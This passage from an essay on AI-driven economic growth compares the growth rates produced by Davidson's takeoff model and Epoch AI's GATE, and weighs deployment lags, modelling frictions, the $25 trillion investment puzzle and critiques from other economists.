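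Construction time also matters more as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubles every ten months, capital tied up for two years in a half-built factory produces nothing while the economy doubles more than once. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The author thinks robot crews could cut construction time to three to six months, and that such delays would slow growth but not prevent it.

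Chips are the main point of dispute. One reader of the series argued that advanced chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it could hold everything else back, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. The author replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to do this, and that building more factories at once can make up for long lead times. GATE assumes steep adjustment costs, which is closer to the reader's view.

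All these rates describe an economy already reorganised around making machines. America's economy produces too many services and consumer goods to fit that description, and the second part of the series finds that the switch would take several years. Better technology would raise growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task for task, the productivity of capital in America has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If output per unit of capital rose by 3% a year for a decade, growth in the sixfold illustration would rise from 34% to 47% a year.

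## The growth rates the simulations produce, and how far to trust them

In the medians of the FTM's runs, world output still grows at an ordinary pace ten years before AI can do every cognitive task. One year before that point, it is growing fast enough to double in a little over eight months. GATE's growth rates climb earlier but less steeply. The models' builders don't take either set of numbers at face value.

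### Ten thousand runs of the FTM

Davidson gave most inputs a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, where aggressive means a faster takeoff. Half the draws for each of these inputs fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. The exception was the training compute needed for full automation, which he drew from the distribution in Cotra's 2020 report after adjustments that included a tenfold increase.

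He also linked some inputs. In runs where spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research tends to grow quickly too, and higher training requirements tend to come with a wider effective FLOP gap. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he suspects that he made these links too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. But no sampled input can leave its range, which makes the extremes milder. He also redrew inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which narrowed the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

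The table gives the median doubling times, with growth rates calculated from them.

| Years before full automation | Software doubles in | GWP doubles in | GWP growth, instantaneous | GWP growth, year on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years | 3.3% | 3% |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years | 8.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 29% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 99% | 169% |

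Growth is therefore already explosive about two years before full automation. If the instantaneous growth rate climbed steadily from 29% to 99% over the year between the last two rows, output would grow by about 90% that year.

Each of these figures is the median growth rate across runs at a fixed date, not the median of the runs' peaks. The middle run at one date is probably not the middle run at another. But a run's peak is at least as high as its growth rate at any date, so the median peak must be at least 99% in instantaneous terms, though how much higher is unknown.

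A rate near 99% is consistent with the capital calculation in the last section. If output per unit of capital rises sixfold over the median takeoff of 2.9 years, that adds about 62% a year to output growth, and capital growing at 34% by the end brings the total to 96%. A longer takeoff makes the peak much lower. For a takeoff of 12.5 years, which only a tenth of the runs exceed, the same sum gives 48%, or roughly 60% year on year.

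Davidson ranked inputs by how much takeoff speed changes when one of them moves from its conservative to its aggressive value. The training compute needed for full automation ranks first and the effective FLOP gap second, followed by the progress lost when more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Each should also affect peak growth, because a shorter takeoff fits the same rise in output into fewer years.

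When Davidson reran the model with training requirements centred on 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. With that shorter takeoff, the calculation above gives an instantaneous peak growth rate of about 139%. This is probably too high, because there would be fewer chips to run AI on if it arrived sooner, and output can't rise sixfold until the world can run enough copies. The ranking also leaves out inputs that affect output directly, such as the saving rate.

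### Deployment lags

In a footnote to his doubling times, Davidson says that the FTM leaves out lags in deploying AI, "strongly suggesting that these GWP growth rates are too high." The model counts a task as automated once AI could readily do it. He uses "readily" to mean that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority, though many would take longer.

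Lags in adopting AI lower peak growth when they differ across industries, so that some industries are only starting as others finish. If every firm adopted AI three years late, growth would reach much the same peak three years later. If differing lags spread the sixfold rise in output per unit of capital over ten years, growth peaks at about 68% year on year, or about 41% if the rise is fourfold. Both rates are still explosive, but they are far below 169%.

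Lags could also make growth more abrupt. Davidson expects longer lags for weaker AI than for stronger AI, and he thinks superhuman AI might remove the obstacles itself. Years of unused capability would then reach the economy all at once. His own forecast for takeoff, which allows for lags, sudden jumps in capability and other factors the simulations omit, has a median of 3 years, almost the same as in the simulations. But he assigns a 10% chance to less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance to more than 20, so the peak is even less certain than it appears from the simulations.

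### What GATE produces by default

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them. In its March 2025 post launching *GATE*, Epoch AI put growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, which implies roughly 6% to 60%. The upper end of that range is the closest thing to a published peak.

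This is well below the FTM's 169%, even though GATE has no ceiling on what extra labour can add. The likely reason is that the gains in GATE arrive over roughly a decade, whereas the FTM's median takeoff lasts about three years.

Potlogea and Ho's growth rates hold only for the pace of automation in their simulations. With a fixed capital stock, 23% growth would require AI to take over at least an eighth of the remaining human tasks in a single year.

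### Three frictions

Potlogea and Ho call the default results "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI added three optional frictions to see what would slow growth down.

The first is an R&D wedge. Firms capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it than would be best for society. GATE represents this by dividing research spending by a number that Potlogea and Ho set at 10. With GATE's exponent of 0.14, this slows progress by only 28%. It is unclear whether the wedge reduces the actual benefit of research. In the appendix to the *GATE* paper, the planner underestimates the benefit but the economy still gets all of it, while in Epoch AI's documentation the benefit itself shrinks.

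The second friction is investor uncertainty. Potlogea and Ho's planner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. In the simulation, AI always passes 30%, and the planner then knows that full automation is possible. By 40% automation, only the effects of the planner's earlier caution remain.

The third friction prevents workers from changing tasks, so people whose work AI takes over leave the labour force permanently. The only remaining gain from automation comes from abundant AI. At GATE's default ρ, the ceiling on output then rises about 40% more slowly for the same pace of automation.

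With all three switched on, world output grows by 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this rate with the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. In the default run, output is probably growing by about 25% a year at that point. Preventing workers from changing tasks would alone reduce growth to about 14%, so it probably accounts for most of the slowdown.

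Growth still becomes explosive around full automation, which Potlogea and Ho take as a sign that the result is robust. However, two of the frictions have little effect by then, because the planner is no longer uncertain and workers' ability to switch tasks hardly matters once AI can do every task. The run is therefore good evidence that growth could be high halfway through automation, but a weak test of peak growth.

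Limiting the share of tasks AI can ever do would be a harder test of the simulated growth rates. Epoch AI reports generally similar results while growth is still rising, if the limit is high enough. But if growth is fastest near full automation, a limit of 80% of tasks would remove the part of the simulation where growth peaks.

### The $25 trillion puzzle

According to Potlogea and Ho, the world's optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The launch post gave a figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and called it unrealistic. These figures are so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which means that bringing full automation forward by even a year or two could be worth an enormous sum.

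Actual spending is far lower. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025, not all of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). GATE's figure for that year is about sixty times as much.

The frictions don't close the gap. The R&D wedge barely changes investment in 2025, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to 15% of world output, or about $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also fear regulation or taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or find drastic change hard to believe. They concede the model may be wrong in ways investors can see, but still conclude that the world may be investing too little.

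Besides foresight, the planner has the advantage of facing no rivals. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin point out on their podcast (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, 2025) that competing laboratories duplicate one another's training runs. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub questions whether the world underinvests at all. Companies ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others, but also some of the dangers.

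The gap in spending is larger than the gap in computing power because GATE makes it so expensive to expand chip production quickly that most of the planner's money covers the extra cost of expanding quickly. With the starting values in Epoch AI's documentation, spending $25 trillion on chips in a year adds only about four times as much computing power as spending $200 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

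### What a missed forecast would refute

In the default run, world growth jumps from about 3% to 23% within a year. Output would have to rise that fast on average across all industries, including mines where people dig by hand. Potlogea and Ho consider such a jump extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the odds at around one in a thousand.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's assumptions do. If growth in 2027 is close to 3%, the default run will have been wrong about the world. The most obvious explanation would be that investors do not behave like the all-knowing planner the model assumes. We would learn much less about whether automation raises growth, because nobody will have made the investments that the run assumes.

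A better test would be whether growth rises as AI does a large share of the world's work. If AI took over tasks as quickly as in the default run and reached 30% of them, but growth stayed at 3%, that would be strong evidence against the production side of the model. That share would be difficult to measure. Even GATE's starting figure of 10% is inferred from world spending on running computers.

Benzell and Fradkin object, more damagingly, that they could find no settings without a takeoff. Even with the highest training requirement that the online version allows, 10^41 FLOP, growth reached 10% in 2030. Potlogea and Ho cite how often large accelerations occur in their simulations as a reason to take explosive growth seriously, but this is weak evidence if the permitted settings almost guarantee acceleration.

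The timing is also sensitive to the effective FLOP gap, whose true value nobody knows. When Fradkin reduced it from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028.

### Why GATE's peak is especially unreliable

GATE's optimiser starts from a guess about how to divide output and computing power in each year, then adjusts the guess until it finds no worthwhile improvement. Epoch AI warns that some results may be optimisation errors and advises users to change the settings slightly to see whether an odd result persists. The *GATE* paper doesn't explain how the method avoids settling on a second-best solution, and its appendix still contains an unfinished drafting note to add that explanation.

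Golub found the growth curves in the online version too jagged and suggested smoothing them. One possible cause is that the solver divides tasks into only 20 blocks, each 5% of all work, when it assigns AI workers. Jaggedness is a particular problem for estimating the peak, because the highest point on a noisy curve tends to be one where the error is positive. The estimated peak will therefore usually be too high, even if the curve is right on average.

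GATE assumes that training has no further use once full automation is reached, so all computing power then goes to running AI workers. This could also create an artificial jump in output. If training had been using half of the computing power, the number of AI workers would double, and output would rise by up to 57% with no new chips or factories. The planner may wind training down gradually, which would spread out the jump, but some of the growth around full automation would still come from this assumption.

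The biggest omission, AI's effect on science and technology outside computing, instead lowers the simulated growth rates. Epoch AI left it out partly because including it would make growth accelerate without limit under many settings, which the optimiser can't handle. A model that included it would need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials, and those limits would help determine the peak.

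Golub likes the model and recommends publication. His main reservation is that many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile because ρ never changes. AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable might later replace or supervise them. Letting ρ change could raise or lower growth in the model. Benzell and Fradkin add that GATE applies the same ρ to every pair of tasks, even ones as unrelated as trimming hedges and driving a bus.

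### Estimates from other models

Other economists expect far less growth. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% in total over ten years.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives growth rates between those of Acemoglu and GATE. In 1,000 simulations of an economy where AI can replace both workers and researchers, growth from 2025 to 2045 averages 5.8% a year, with a median of 4.6%. If AI only assists people, the average is 2.0%, against 1.8% with no AI.

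RAND's model does let AI speed up research in general, so its lower figures must have another cause. Investment is a likely one. Sytsma assumes the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on computing hardware, while GATE's planner starts by spending 24% of world output on AI as a whole. Sytsma finds that the share spent on hardware is one of the two inputs that best predict how much growth autonomous AI adds.

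Peak growth can also be much higher than a twenty-year average. An economy that grew by 2% a year until 2040 and by 18% a year for the next five years would average 5.8%. In the runs where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than it would be if AI only assisted people.
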